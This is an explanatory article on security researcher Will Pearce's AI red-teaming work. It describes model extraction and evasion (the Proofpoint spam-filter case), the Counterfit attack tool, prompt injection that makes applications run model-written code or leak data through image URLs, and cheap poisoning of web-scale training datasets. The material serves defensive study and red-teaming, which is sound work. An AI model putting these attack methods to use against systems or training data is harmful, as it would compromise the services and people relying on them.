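# Will Pearce on AI red teaming and offensive machine learning security

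## First attacks on and with machine learning, 2019–2020

Will Pearce is a security researcher who attacks machine learning systems with their owners' permission and builds machine learning tools for other professional hackers. He started in conventional security testing at Silent Break Security, a consultancy in Lehi, Utah, where he broke into clients' networks to show them their weaknesses. He also taught other testers a course named Dark Side Ops, according to the biography in InfoconDB's *Will Pearce*. In 2020 he moved to Microsoft to lead the red team of its Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. In *Machine Learning and the Optimization of Virtual Personae for Phishing, Mostly*, Pearce (2022) gave his job as security researcher at the chip company NVIDIA. He later founded the security firm Dreadnode with Nick Landers, who had been technical lead at Silent Break and his partner in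 most of the early research.

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, with permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The term comes from military exercises. AI red teaming applies the idea to systems that contain machine learning models, including the software around the model. Pearce has tended to play down the difference between AI red teaming and traditional red teaming. In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 episode of Microsoft's podcast Security Unlocked, he pointed out that a model file sits on a server like any other file, so many traditional break-in skills still apply. Testers also need some understanding of how the algorithms work and how to alter an input to get a particular output.

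### Five attacks on a model

Many of the early targets were classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, or malware and harmless files. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels. Many classifiers also produce a confidence score, a number for how strongly the input points to a category.

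In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Pearce and Giorgio Severi, then a PhD student at Northeastern University, ranked three kinds of model output by their usefulness to an attacker. A label alone, such as "cat", is good. A label with a score is better, and scores for every category, such as 850 for cat and 149 for dog, are best. Suppose an attacker changes one detail of a picture and the label is still "cat". The attacker learns almost nothing from the label alone. But if the score for cat has fallen from 850 to 790, the attacker knows the change helped and can build on it in the next attempt.

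Pearce and Severi sorted the attacks into five classes. Extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers to many inputs. The attacker needs a starting set of inputs and a way to submit them and see the model's answers. The slides' advice on when to use extraction is "All the time". Evasion means changing an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, such as altering malware so that a scanner passes it as clean.

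The next two attacks target the training data. Inversion reconstructs information about that data from the model's outputs. For example, an attacker can search for the image that a face recogniser most confidently labels as a particular person, and so obtain a rough likeness of them. Membership inference determines only whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and it matters when presence in the data is itself private, as with patients in a clinic's records.

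In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model is deployed so that the finished model misbehaves. This requires access to the training data, which the other attacks don't need.

### Proof Pudding

The best-known early example of extraction leading to evasion is Pearce and Landers' own. Proofpoint sells email security to companies, and its Email Protection product wrote spam scores into message headers, the lines of technical data that mail programs normally hide. Describing the discovery on Security Unlocked, Pearce recalled that he would send an email, get one back, and find a number such as 900 in its headers. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint traced the leak to bounced mail. When a message went to an address that did not exist, a customer's own mail server could return it to the sender with the scores still attached.

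That gave the two researchers everything they needed for extraction. They sent the Enron emails, a large public collection from the collapsed energy company, through the filter and recorded the scores. Each message received several, and according to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers used simple correlation to pick the one that best tracked the filter's overall assessment of an email. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer. They then reduced each email to a "bag of words", a tally of the words it contains, ignoring their order, and trained a small neural network to predict the score from the tally.

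With a copy on their own machine, they could try as many variations as they liked without Proofpoint seeing any of them. MITRE ATLAS lists "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" among the samples that scored well, and "software", "99" and "unsub" among those that scored badly. "Unsub" presumably comes from the unsubscribe links in bulk mail. "Tyson" looks like an accident of the training data, but it is hard to know whether the real filter shared it, because a copy trained only on Enron's mail may have picked up quirks of its own.

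An attacker can tolerate a fair number of those, because the copy only has to be right about which changes raise the score, and the attacker can test the most promising changes against the real filter afterwards. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of MITRE ATLAS, separated faithful copies from rougher ones, a distinction that later accounts often drop. In the version preserved on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, "extraction" means a copy about as faithful as the original, while the Proofpoint case is "replication", a rougher copy good enough for reconnaissance. Pearce and most others use a looser definition of extraction that covers both.

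In the last step, evasion, the researchers wrote malicious emails that got favourable scores from the live system and so bypassed it, according to MITRE ATLAS. The entry gives no figures for how many emails they tried or how many reached an inbox. This omission matters because an email with a better score may still be blocked. Proofpoint drew the same distinction in its main objection, replying that the score Pearce and Landers copied was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam.

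Landers and Pearce presented the work on 7 September 2019 at DerbyCon, a hacker conference, and released the code as Proof Pudding. By Pearce's account, the code was a mess of about fifteen files and several services, which is partly why he later wrote Counterfit, a Microsoft tool that automates this kind of attack.

### A severity score of 3.7

On 30 March 2020 the flaw received an entry in the CVE list, a public register of known software vulnerabilities, each with its own number. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* describes a leak of scores that lets an attacker build "a copy-cat Machine Learning Classification model" and write emails that score well. The entry lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

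The first official rating was far higher. The scoring system, CVSS, adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for the damage it does to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) shows that on 2 April the US National Vulnerability Database rated the attack easy, with high damage to confidentiality and integrity. Under the standard formula, that comes to 3.9 for ease plus 5.2 for damage, or 9.1, a critical flaw. On 5 May, after the database had added a link to a notice from Proofpoint, its analysts re-rated the attack as difficult, the loss of confidentiality as low and the loss of integrity as nil. That comes to 2.2 plus 1.4, which the formula rounds up to 3.7. The history records no reason for the change, but the new rating is identical to the one in Proofpoint's advisory.

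Proofpoint said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, that the copied engine dealt only with spam and had no part in catching malware, and that the vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. All of this would make the attack less effective, but the claims come from the company selling the product, and the advisory includes no test of whether a copied model becomes outdated that quickly. The rules could change every five minutes without changing how the underlying model scores the word "asset".

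Even if 3.7 is about right for most customers, CVSS is awkward to apply to this attack. Its integrity metric covers whether an attacker can alter data that the system holds or protects, but here the attacker alters only their own email. The filter runs as designed and reaches the wrong verdict. Whether that is a total loss of integrity or none is close to a matter of taste, which probably explains some of the drop from 9.1. The fix is also odd, because it doesn't affect a copy of the filter that somebody has already trained. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses at the filter, and said they could also remove the score headers, but either step only stops attackers from getting new scores.

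The flaw was also hard to classify. The database first listed it under improper input validation, then in 2021 moved it to a category that OpenCVE (2020) lists as "Incorrect Comparison". As a result, CVEfeed's page now lists buffer overflows and SQL injection as related attack patterns, though neither is relevant to the case. The AI Vulnerability Database, which was built for such flaws, classifies it more accurately as an adversarial example that arises once a model is in use (AVID, 2023).

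### Machine learning as the attacker's tool

Proof Pudding came out of a talk that was mostly about other ways for red teams to use machine learning. In the abstract for *42*, Landers and Pearce (2019) complained that, beyond direct attacks on defenders' products, research on using machine learning for red teams was hard to find. They promised code to fill some of the gap, including a program that learned by trial and error to operate like a human hacker. A month earlier, at BSides Las Vegas, Pearce and Landers (2019) had covered similar ground in *Scheming with Machines*, with a system that recommended an operator's next command based on past operations. Pearce's list of talks on GitHub includes one more from this period, at BSides Salt Lake City in 2020.

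Pearce had set out the reasoning in November 2018, in NetSPI's *Machine Learning for Red Teams, Part 1*. Defenders collect data from millions of machines and train models on it, so they learn from every failed attack. Attackers cannot match that, because collecting more data makes more noise and gets them caught, but they can make better use of the little they already have. Pearce guessed that attackers gathered under 1% of the information available on a network and used under 3% of what they gathered, though he told readers not to fixate on the percentages.

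His test case was sandbox detection. Many security products first open suspicious email attachments in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts can watch what they do. A red team imitating a real intruder wants its program to do nothing there, since an analyst who sees it run will learn the team's methods and block them. Silent Break's testers already began by collecting each machine's process list, the list of programs running on it, and an experienced tester could usually tell an office worker's computer from a sandbox at a glance. The 2018 post described a neural network trained on 190 such lists to do the same. Pearce reported that it correctly identified all three new machines he tried it on, one real and two sandboxes.

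Pearce, Landers and Nancy Fulda, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, turned this into an academic paper, *Machine Learning for Offensive Security* (2020). The team had 384 process lists from phishing exercises, of which 324 came from real computers and 60 from sandboxes. They reduced each list to the number of processes running, the number of user accounts and the ratio between them. Real computers averaged 89 processes and sandboxes 31, mainly because people leave a lot of programs open, while a sandbox starts up, runs one file and shuts down.

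They trained a decision tree and a small neural network. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, which the training procedure picks to separate the groups. The tree was 94.80% accurate and the neural network 92.71%. The team preferred the tree because a tester can read it and see why it gave its answer, and few red teams employ data scientists.

### What 94.80% amounts to

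The team trained the tree on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining 77 lists, of which 67 came from real computers and 10 from sandboxes. A program that labeled every list "real" would get 67 right, or 87%. The tree got 73 right, six more than that program would.

Accuracy hides this because it treats every mistake alike. The paper's breakdown by class gives enough to reconstruct the individual results:

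| | Tree answered "real" | Tree answered "sandbox" |
|---|---|---|
| 67 real computers | 66 | 1 |
| 10 sandboxes | 3 | 7 |

Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. The tree answered "sandbox" eight times and was right seven times, for a precision of 7/8, or 0.88. Recall is the share of the actual cases that the model finds. There were ten sandboxes and it found seven, so recall is 0.70. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low; for sandboxes it is 0.78. For real computers, F1 is 0.97. (The paper also prints the four counts separately, with one false positive and three false negatives. It appears to have swapped the labels: if "real" is the positive answer, as its 66 true positives imply, the three missed sandboxes are the false positives.)

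The recall of 0.70 is the figure that matters to a red team. Pearce and colleagues wrote that avoiding a sandbox is far more important than running successfully on a real machine, and they called the F1 score for sandboxes lower than acceptable. It is strange, then, that they described both models in the introduction as "accurate enough to trust with automated malware deployment decisions". A tool that misses three in ten sandboxes should not run unattended, particularly if a single email may pass through several. The 0.70 is also very uncertain because it is based on only ten cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to about 89%.

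The comparison between the two models is even less reliable. No whole number of correct answers out of 77 gives 92.71%. The figure fits both 89 out of 96, a quarter of the data, and 356 out of 384, the full dataset, including the examples the network had trained on. Either way, the two models were probably tested on different examples, so the tree's two-point lead means little.

Nobody independently confirmed which machines were sandboxes, either. An analyst labeled each machine from its process list, and the models then learned from numbers drawn from the same list. The accuracy therefore measures how well a model imitates Silent Break's analysts. That is useful if the aim is to save them time, but if an analyst mistook a sandbox for a real computer, a model that made the same mistake would be counted as correct.

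Pearce and colleagues acknowledged many of the other limitations. The data set was small by machine learning standards, and they had not cleaned it; one supposedly ordinary computer had 17 users and was more likely a server. Sandboxes could also change overnight and make the model useless. Most sandboxes still ran Windows 7, while most office computers had moved to Windows 10, which starts many more processes by default, so the models may have partly learned to tell older operating systems from newer ones. Pearce and colleagues also recognized that an analyst could fool their classifier. It ran on the attackers' server and relied on whatever process list it received, so an analyst could send a false list and obtain the malware.

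## Microsoft's AI red team and the Counterfit tool, 2020–2022

Microsoft's AI red team already existed when Pearce arrived in 2020. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, whose job title was "data cowboy", wrote in a column for SC Media that he founded it in 2018, though CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019. He and Pearce both worked in the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. Pearce told Security Unlocked that he spent his days building tools, doing research and attacking models "wherever they live inside Microsoft". He knew how to run an attack but had no formal training in data science, and some of his teammates were very experienced data scientists and machine learning engineers who understood the algorithms in depth.

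If a product was already on sale, Pearce usually set it up in the team's own Azure account, as any customer could, attacked it there and sent the developers a report. If a service was unfinished or the stakes were high, the team first agreed with the developers on an official project, with a schedule and rules of engagement (what the testers could attack and how). The team picked some targets for the damage an attacker could do and others, he admitted, for "style points". Projects typically took one and a half to three months, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress-test their system* (2022).

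Each project ended with a report on the team's work and recommendations. The hard part was getting developers to care. In an ordinary network test, a red team can show that it took over an administrator's account or copied a database of personal records, and the danger is obvious. A team that attacks an image classifier may have only a picture of a dog that the model now labels a cat. Pearce called this "a harder sell" and said much of the work was showing teams their risks without resorting to toy examples.

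Language models memorise some of their training text, and Pearce said that people could extract personal information from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Companies know which privacy rules apply to a database of personal information, but it was less clear whether the same rules apply to a model that has memorised it. Pearce thought security staff would say they do, but that many data scientists had not thought that far.

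### The $20 receipt

Pearce's other example was expense fraud. An employee spends $20, changes the 2 on the receipt to a 3, claims $30 and keeps the extra $10. He explained that in many automated systems, a person checks the model's answer if its confidence is below 90%. Otherwise the system accepts the answer.

The rule works reasonably well when nobody has tampered with the receipt. A crumpled or faded receipt tends to get a low score, and a person reviews it. But the score measures how strongly the image resembles what the model learned to call a 3, not whether the customer paid $30. An attacker who controls the image can try to produce a wrong answer with a high score.

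Pearce didn't say how his team altered the digit. If the employee edits the receipt so that anyone would read $30, this is ordinary forgery. The model has read the receipt correctly, and a human checker would probably approve it too. If the change is a faint pattern that people overlook, a human checker would see $20 and reject the claim, so the attacker has to get past the 90% rule.

Suppose the model is initially 97% confident that the digit is a 2. The attacker makes small changes until the model classifies it as a 3 with 52% confidence. Many evasion algorithms search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so they would stop about here, and the receipt would go to a person. The attacker therefore has to keep going until the model classifies the digit as a 3 with, say, 93% confidence, so that the system pays out $30 without anyone looking at the receipt.

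So the rule makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Having a person check a random sample of the high-confidence readings would help, as would comparing receipts with card payments. Pearce named no expense system and gave no success rate, so it is unknown how well the attack worked in practice.

### How Counterfit works

Pearce wrote Counterfit because he was tired of writing a new script for every attack. Researchers had published free libraries of attack algorithms, but most handled only one or two types of data, and he had to test models that used many types. He also wanted a command-line tool like the hacking tools he was used to. The name is a pun on "fit", data scientists' word for training a model, so to "counterfit" a model is to steal it.

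Microsoft released the tool as open source on 3 May 2021. The company had surveyed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. In the announcement, Pearce and Siva Kumar promised attacks that "evade and steal AI models". But Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), published that December, describes the first release as providing evasion attacks and lists extraction among the additions, so the tool, though named after model theft, seems to have launched without a ready-made way to steal models.

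The security researcher Johann Rehberger tried the early version on Husky AI, his own classifier for pictures of huskies, and wrote up the trial in Embrace The Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*. He wanted the classifier to accept a photograph of a plush rabbit. The process has four steps:

1. **Connect the target.** The user writes a short piece of code that loads some sample inputs, submits them to the model and returns its scores. The model can run in any cloud or on a local machine. Rehberger used a model file on the same machine, and the classifier gave the rabbit a score of 0.02 for "husky".
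2. **Choose an attack.** Counterfit contains few algorithms of its own. It mostly wraps existing libraries, at first the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, so that the same commands work for all of them. Rehberger chose HopSkipJump, which starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original picture. Near the point where the answer would change back, it tries many small variations to find the best direction for the next move.
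3. **Set the options and run it.** By default, HopSkipJump could take up to 50 rounds, with as many as 1,000 test queries in a round.
4. **Look at the results.** Counterfit logs every input and output and saves the picture from before and after the attack.

The attack made the classifier label the rabbit as a husky, and Rehberger found the tool fast and easy to use. However, the altered picture was so distorted that a person would probably have noticed. Some other attacks crashed, and he had to debug how Counterfit handled image dimensions.

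The choice of attack depends on the type of data. The guide to version 1.1.0 of Microsoft's *Counterfit* lists 19 attacks on text, such as TextFooler. Its much longer list of attacks on images includes simple edits, such as blurring, cropping and pasting on emoji, as well as calculated changes to pixels. Other attacks work on tables, such as records of credit card payments. HopSkipJump can attack images and tables but not text.

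Microsoft proposed three uses for Counterfit. Red teams could start an operation with ready-made attacks and connect Counterfit to their existing hacking tools. Companies could use it as a vulnerability scanner, running the same set of attacks on many models at regular intervals and comparing the results. Engineers could use its logs to understand how their models fail or to build a detector for similar attacks.

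Pearce compared scanning with Counterfit to a monthly network scan, in which a company lists its flaws, patches them and scans again. The comparison is a bit generous to Counterfit. A network scanner mostly finds known flaws, many of which have patches. Developers can retrain a classifier that an attack has fooled, but another search may well find another input that works. When asked how Counterfit helps to stop model theft, Pearce laughed and said "it doesn't", because it is an offensive tool.

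### Advice for attackers of models

In November 2021 Pearce and Severi gave their talk at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, to help professional hackers get started with machine learning. In their slides, they call extraction "the most fundamental attack primitive", meaning a building block for other attacks. An attacker who extracts a model chooses all the inputs, which can be ordinary ones. Practising on the copy, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's filter, works because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, a property called transferability.

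Attacks that fool a copy of a model often fool the original too, but not always. Will Schroeder of the security firm SpecterOps tried this approach in *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), attacking three detectors he had built to find obfuscated PowerShell scripts, which are Windows scripts scrambled to hide what they do. He ran 3,000 scripts through each detector, recorded whether it classified them as normal or obfuscated, and trained copies on the results. He then altered scripts to fool the copies, but the original detectors still caught them.

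Schroeder asked Pearce for help, and Pearce pointed out the advantage of scores over labels alone. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a score with a thousand possible values can carry almost ten. A copy trained on scores can therefore match the original much more closely with the same number of queries.

Pearce also passed on machine learning researcher Hyrum Anderson's insight that the task is an optimisation problem. Schroeder had been altering the measurements that a detector takes from a script, but had no good way to turn the new numbers back into a working script. He then wrote a set of additions that didn't change what a script did, and had an algorithm search for the combination that lowered the score most. After 30 minutes he had a script that was 23% longer and scored about 35 out of 100, under the threshold of 50. It also fooled one of the other two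 detectors.

This supports Pearce's advice on scores better than his advice on extraction. The successful search ran against the original detector and used the copy only to choose which additions to try. Schroeder also knew which 446 features the detectors measured, which a real attacker would have to work out.

Pearce and Severi also told testers to save everything they made, including successful inputs, algorithm settings and trained models, to reduce the effort needed for later attacks. The following year, when Pearce had moved to NVIDIA, they tested part of this idea with Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. In *Bad Citrus*, Severi, Pearce and Oprea (2022) asked how an attacker with a library of saved models should choose one to use against a new target. Their method alters patches of an image and records how a model's scores change. It treats two models as close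 if their scores change in similar ways when the same patches are altered.

They compared 13 image classifiers and found that attacks tended to transfer better between close models. The correlation between distance and success averaged −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. It ranged from −0.87 for one target to about zero for another.

At the default settings, the method also needs 128,000 queries to the target, 1,000 for variations of each of 128 images. The attacker makes these queries only once per target, so the method can still be worthwhile. If attacking the target directly took 10,000 queries per image, for example, the method would break even at the thirteenth image, assuming that every attack transferred. It also requires scores, so an attacker who sees only labels has to use algorithms like HopSkipJump instead. A company that hides its scores therefore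 makes attacks harder, but not impossible.

When the team tried the method on a commercial machine learning service, they had to save their altered images as JPG files, which made the attacks less effective. JPG compression discards fine detail, which often includes the alterations that make an attack work. Pearce and Severi had warned about this problem at Black Hat.

The number of queries is one reason ordinary security still matters. The slides give logging and access management as two examples of existing practices that carry over to machine learning. A company that logs the queries to its model may notice a customer who submits 128,000 slightly different pictures, and if it also controls access, it can limit that customer or cut them off. An attacker who extracts a model slowly with ordinary inputs is much harder to spot, and the logs don't record what happens to the copy afterwards.

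Many weaknesses have little to do with the model. On Security Unlocked, Pearce gave the example of engineers who put a model on a public website and leave secrets, such as passwords, in the code. He also said companies did not keep inventories of their models, so their security staff might not know which models they had to protect.

### "Offense drives defense"

Nic Fillingham, one of the podcast's hosts, raised the obvious objection to Counterfit: what would stop criminals from using it to evade or steal models? "I don't have a good answer for you," Pearce said. He then fell back on a principle he had already mentioned, that "offense drives defense". Spelled out, his argument goes roughly like this:

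1. Attackers will go after machine learning whether or not Microsoft releases a tool.
2. A free tool makes attacks easier for everybody, including people who test their own systems.
3. Organisations that see more attacks will add protections.
4. If they don't see more attacks, criminals aren't interested and the release has done little harm.

The argument that releasing Counterfit does more good than harm assumes that criminals were going to attack machine learning systems anyway. Pearce said that machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers", that nobody had yet seen widespread abuse, and that his team might have "missed the mark completely". If criminals weren't interested, that assumption might be wrong, and a convenient tool could help to change their minds. Pearce replied that new attacks came out every year and that the whole point was to get ahead of them, which was sensible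 but still a forecast.

Counterfit mostly repackaged algorithms that anyone could already download, which helps Pearce's case. A skilled criminal would have gained little from it beyond convenience. But Pearce wrote it for that convenience, and it would save a criminal the same work.

The claim that organisations would respond is the weakest part. To respond to an increase in attacks, a company has to notice it, and Pearce had just told the hosts that many machine learning systems kept no logs for security purposes. This also undermines his reassurance about a lack of attacks, since a company without logs would see none either way. It was also unclear what protections a company should add. SpecterOps quotes Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, as having said around 2018 that all defences so far assumed "unrealistically easy threat models". A test could still be useful,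 because companies could hide scores, limit queries and send more decisions to people, but they had no dependable way to fix the model itself.

The release was probably still a good idea. It made attacks slightly more convenient for criminals, but it also let security testers who knew nothing about machine learning start testing models. That benefit is more modest than the slogan implies, because more testing doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the models.

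### What became of Counterfit

Some defenders did build on the tool. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind MITRE ATLAS, already had a platform called CALDERA that automatically imitates particular attackers. In March 2023 it announced Arsenal, a plug-in developed with Microsoft that lets CALDERA run Counterfit's attacks (MITRE, 2023). Even a security team with little background in machine learning could then practise against an attacker who breaks into a network and attacks a model there. At launch, Arsenal had only a limited number of attacker profiles.

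By then Microsoft's red team was moving on to chatbots and other generative AI, for which Counterfit was a poor fit. Its evasion attacks look for an input that changes a classifier's answer from one category to another. A chatbot writes free text, and may write something different each time it gets the same prompt, so a testing tool also needs a way to judge whether a reply is harmful. In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, which can use a second language model as the judge. The company said that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but "did not meet our needs" for generative AI (Microsoft, 2024). Siva Kumar told CSO Online that when GPT-4 arrived, "the tool that we had changed; actually, it broke", presumably meaning Counterfit.

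Counterfit no longer appears to be maintained. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, its code last changed on 4 October 2023, and it still had 24 open issues in March 2025. Microsoft had not formally archived the project at that point, and people could still download and use it. Arsenal's last recorded change was in August 2023. Pearce had said in 2021 that Counterfit would soon need a developer to handle its day-to-day maintenance.

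## From NVIDIA's assessment framework to Dreadnode's hacking challenges, 2022–2025

At NVIDIA, Pearce led another AI red team, made up of professional hackers and data scientists who tested the company's own systems. In June 2023, he and his colleague Joseph Lucas described how the team organised this work in *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, published on NVIDIA's technical blog.

Pearce and Lucas's framework starts from three kinds of risk the company wants to avoid. Technical risk is the possibility that an attacker compromises a system through a vulnerability. Reputational risk covers model behaviour that reflects badly on the company, and compliance risk covers broken rules that lead to fines or lost business. They compared these risks to coloured lenses on one light, because a single break-in can involve all three.

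The framework also divides a model's life into eight stages: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. An intruder who gets into one stage can often affect the others, so Pearce and Lucas recommended barriers between them. For example, pickles, a common Python file format for saving models, can run hidden code when opened. A company could let researchers keep using them during development, but block them elsewhere and convert finished models to a safer format.

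The assessment itself has four phases, which suit different people:

| Phase | What testers look for | Who has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Which systems exist and how to reach them | Existing security teams |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary software and network flaws | Existing security teams |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference, poisoning | Machine learning researchers |
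| Harm and abuse | Malicious uses, bias, models that don't suit their setting | Responsible AI teams |

NVIDIA preferred to put these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones, so they could learn from each other. Pearce and Lucas also suggested scenarios for teams to discuss. In one, monitoring staff notice somebody sending a well-known dataset to a model, which is roughly what Proofpoint would have seen when Pearce and Landers sent it the Enron emails.

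The framework is mostly a classification system. Pearce and Lucas said that it organises processes but doesn't prescribe them. It offers no method for ranking findings or deciding when a team has tested enough. It is most clearly useful when a flaw belongs in two categories.

### When an application runs what a model writes

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about sales figures. The language model writes a short Python program for each question, and the application runs it and shows the result. Python's exec and eval functions make this easy because they run text as code.

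Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. An attacker can use it to make the model write a different program, such as one that reads private files on the server. The application runs whatever the model writes, so it runs that program too.

Pearce and Lucas listed the flaw under both model and technical vulnerabilities. Someone who tested only the model would report that it can be persuaded to write bad code, which many developers would dismiss, while someone who tested only the software might assume that the text came from a trusted source. Together, the two weaknesses can give an attacker control of the server. Showing that risk also avoids the "harder sell" that Pearce had complained about at Microsoft, because developers already know why a stranger shouldn't run code on their servers.

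In October 2025, after Pearce had left, NVIDIA's red team published its three most significant findings from assessments of dozens of AI applications. The same flaw, running model-written code, came first. Lucas was a co-author, according to NVIDIA's *Joseph Lucas*. The team warned that filters may not help, because an attacker can disguise a malicious command in several layers. It advised developers to work out what the user wants from the model's reply, then choose from a fixed set of approved functions. If an application must run new code, the team recommended using a sandbox.

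The next finding concerned retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Some applications fetched documents that the user had no permission to read. Others drew on sources that outsiders could write to, such as a user's inbox, so an attacker could deliver a prompt injection by email. The last finding was that some chat windows automatically loaded images from addresses the model wrote. An attacker could have the model put private data into the address, and the user's browser would send the data to the attacker's server.

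None of these findings needs any of the five model attacks in the 2023 table. Prompt injection gets the attacker in, and ordinary software mistakes do most of the damage. This fits Pearce's view that traditional break-in skills still apply, although the team was looking for security flaws in applications and gave no counts, so the ranking is its own judgement. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, the team still called code execution the highest-impact risk. It added that instructions telling a model to behave, or a second model checking the first, routinely fail, and that companies should put their controls outside the model. (One of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own.)

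### Poisoning a dataset for $60

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could gain access to a model's training data. Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker already had this access. Pearce, then at NVIDIA, is fifth of the nine authors.

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and people who want to train on them download the pictures themselves, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses. The team called this split-view poisoning because the people who download the pictures may see different ones from those the list's makers saw.

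At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. In a trial on their own computers, the researchers swapped 1,000 images, and models trained on the result misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. The $60 figure somewhat understates the cost of such an attack, because an attacker can change pictures but not captions and so needs images whose captions suit the purpose. For the trial, the researchers allowed themselves up to $1,000 worth of domains, which is still very cheap.

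Their other attack, frontrunning, targets collections built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before Wikipedia copies the page stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini and colleagues proposed defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders would then discard any picture that didn't match. But websites often resize and recompress pictures. By August 2022 about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed at least slightly, so a strict check would have discarded about 45% of the collection, although the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample of websites they examined. They suggested defending against frontrunning by copying pages in a random order or holding back recent edits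 until moderators had checked them.

The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out a split-view attack. They notified the maintainers of all ten collections in the study, and six adopted the recommended checks. Three large collections that came out after the paper still had no hashes.

### From DEF CON to Crucible

Pearce also taught others to attack models during these years. He helped design and host a 2022 contest for the AI Village, a community that runs events at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to his biography at the training company SANS. It was a capture the flag (CTF) contest, in which participants break a practice system to reveal a secret string, the flag, that proves they succeeded. More than 3,000 people spent a month on its 22 challenges, Pearce and his co-authors reported in NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*.

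One challenge required a membership inference attack. Contestants sent images to a classifier to work out which ones it had been trained on, and those images spelled out the flag, D3FC0N. Some contestants changed pixels at random until the classifier responded. Others guessed that the organisers had used a public set of handwritten characters and tried images from it.

Nobody solved the hardest challenge during the contest, which was to reconstruct the image that had poisoned a model from over 800 billion possibilities. The next day, the organisers hinted that the colours probably came from the default palette of a popular charting tool, and a competitor solved it within hours. The competitor said they had been working with 16 million colours, when only nine were needed.

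Lucas had already written a set of practice challenges, *HackThisAI*. He later noted that its format had shaped the 2022 and 2023 contests and inspired a "much higher-quality offering" at Dreadnode. The 2023 contest had 27 challenges, according to *Kaggle DEFCON31* by Repossi (2023), who finished 75th of 1,345. Rob Mulla went through the solutions in a video, *AI CTF Solutions*, and later became the lead author of Dreadnode's study of its own challenges.

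In *Dreadnode*, an interview published by Decibel, one of the company's investors, Pearce and Landers said they founded Dreadnode because if they didn't push the limits of AI as an attacker's tool, "someone else will", probably with bad intentions. Pearce had made the same argument for releasing Counterfit, with the same slogan, "offense drives defense". This time they also had a business, which raised $14 million and sells Strikes, for training and testing AI agents that attack systems, and Spyglass, for testing AI products already in use, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*.

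Dreadnode's first platform, Crucible, is a free collection of hacking challenges. They cover most of the classic attacks on models as well as prompt injection, according to the company's *Welcome to Crucible*. People can type messages into a chat page or write a program to send them. Dreadnode later reused some of the challenges to test AI agents in *AIRTBench* (2025).

At DEF CON in 2024, contestants could report flaws in a language model through either Crucible or Inspect, a British government tool that automates testing. The winner, a researcher at Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, found Crucible easier to start with but called Inspect's automation "a huge boost".

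### 214,271 attempts

In April 2025, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode published figures on the same question in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 400 days of attacks by 1,674 users on Crucible's 30 language model challenges. Users who automated any of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Pearce and Landers are among the paper's seven authors. Dreadnode sells tools for automated attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

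Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users could retry and eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Counting each user once for every challenge they tried gives 6,627 user-challenge pairs, with an average of about 32 attempts per pair. If each attempt independently had a 1.97% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.9803³², or about 47%.

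The match is partly luck, since the challenges varied widely in difficulty. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest to 0.03% on the hardest, brig1, in which users had to trick an agent into running system commands. Brig1 drew 55,201 attempts, more than a quarter of the total. Without it, the overall success rate per attempt would be about 2.6%.

### Does automation deserve the credit?

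The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts behind the comparison:

| How the user worked | User-challenge pairs | Solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
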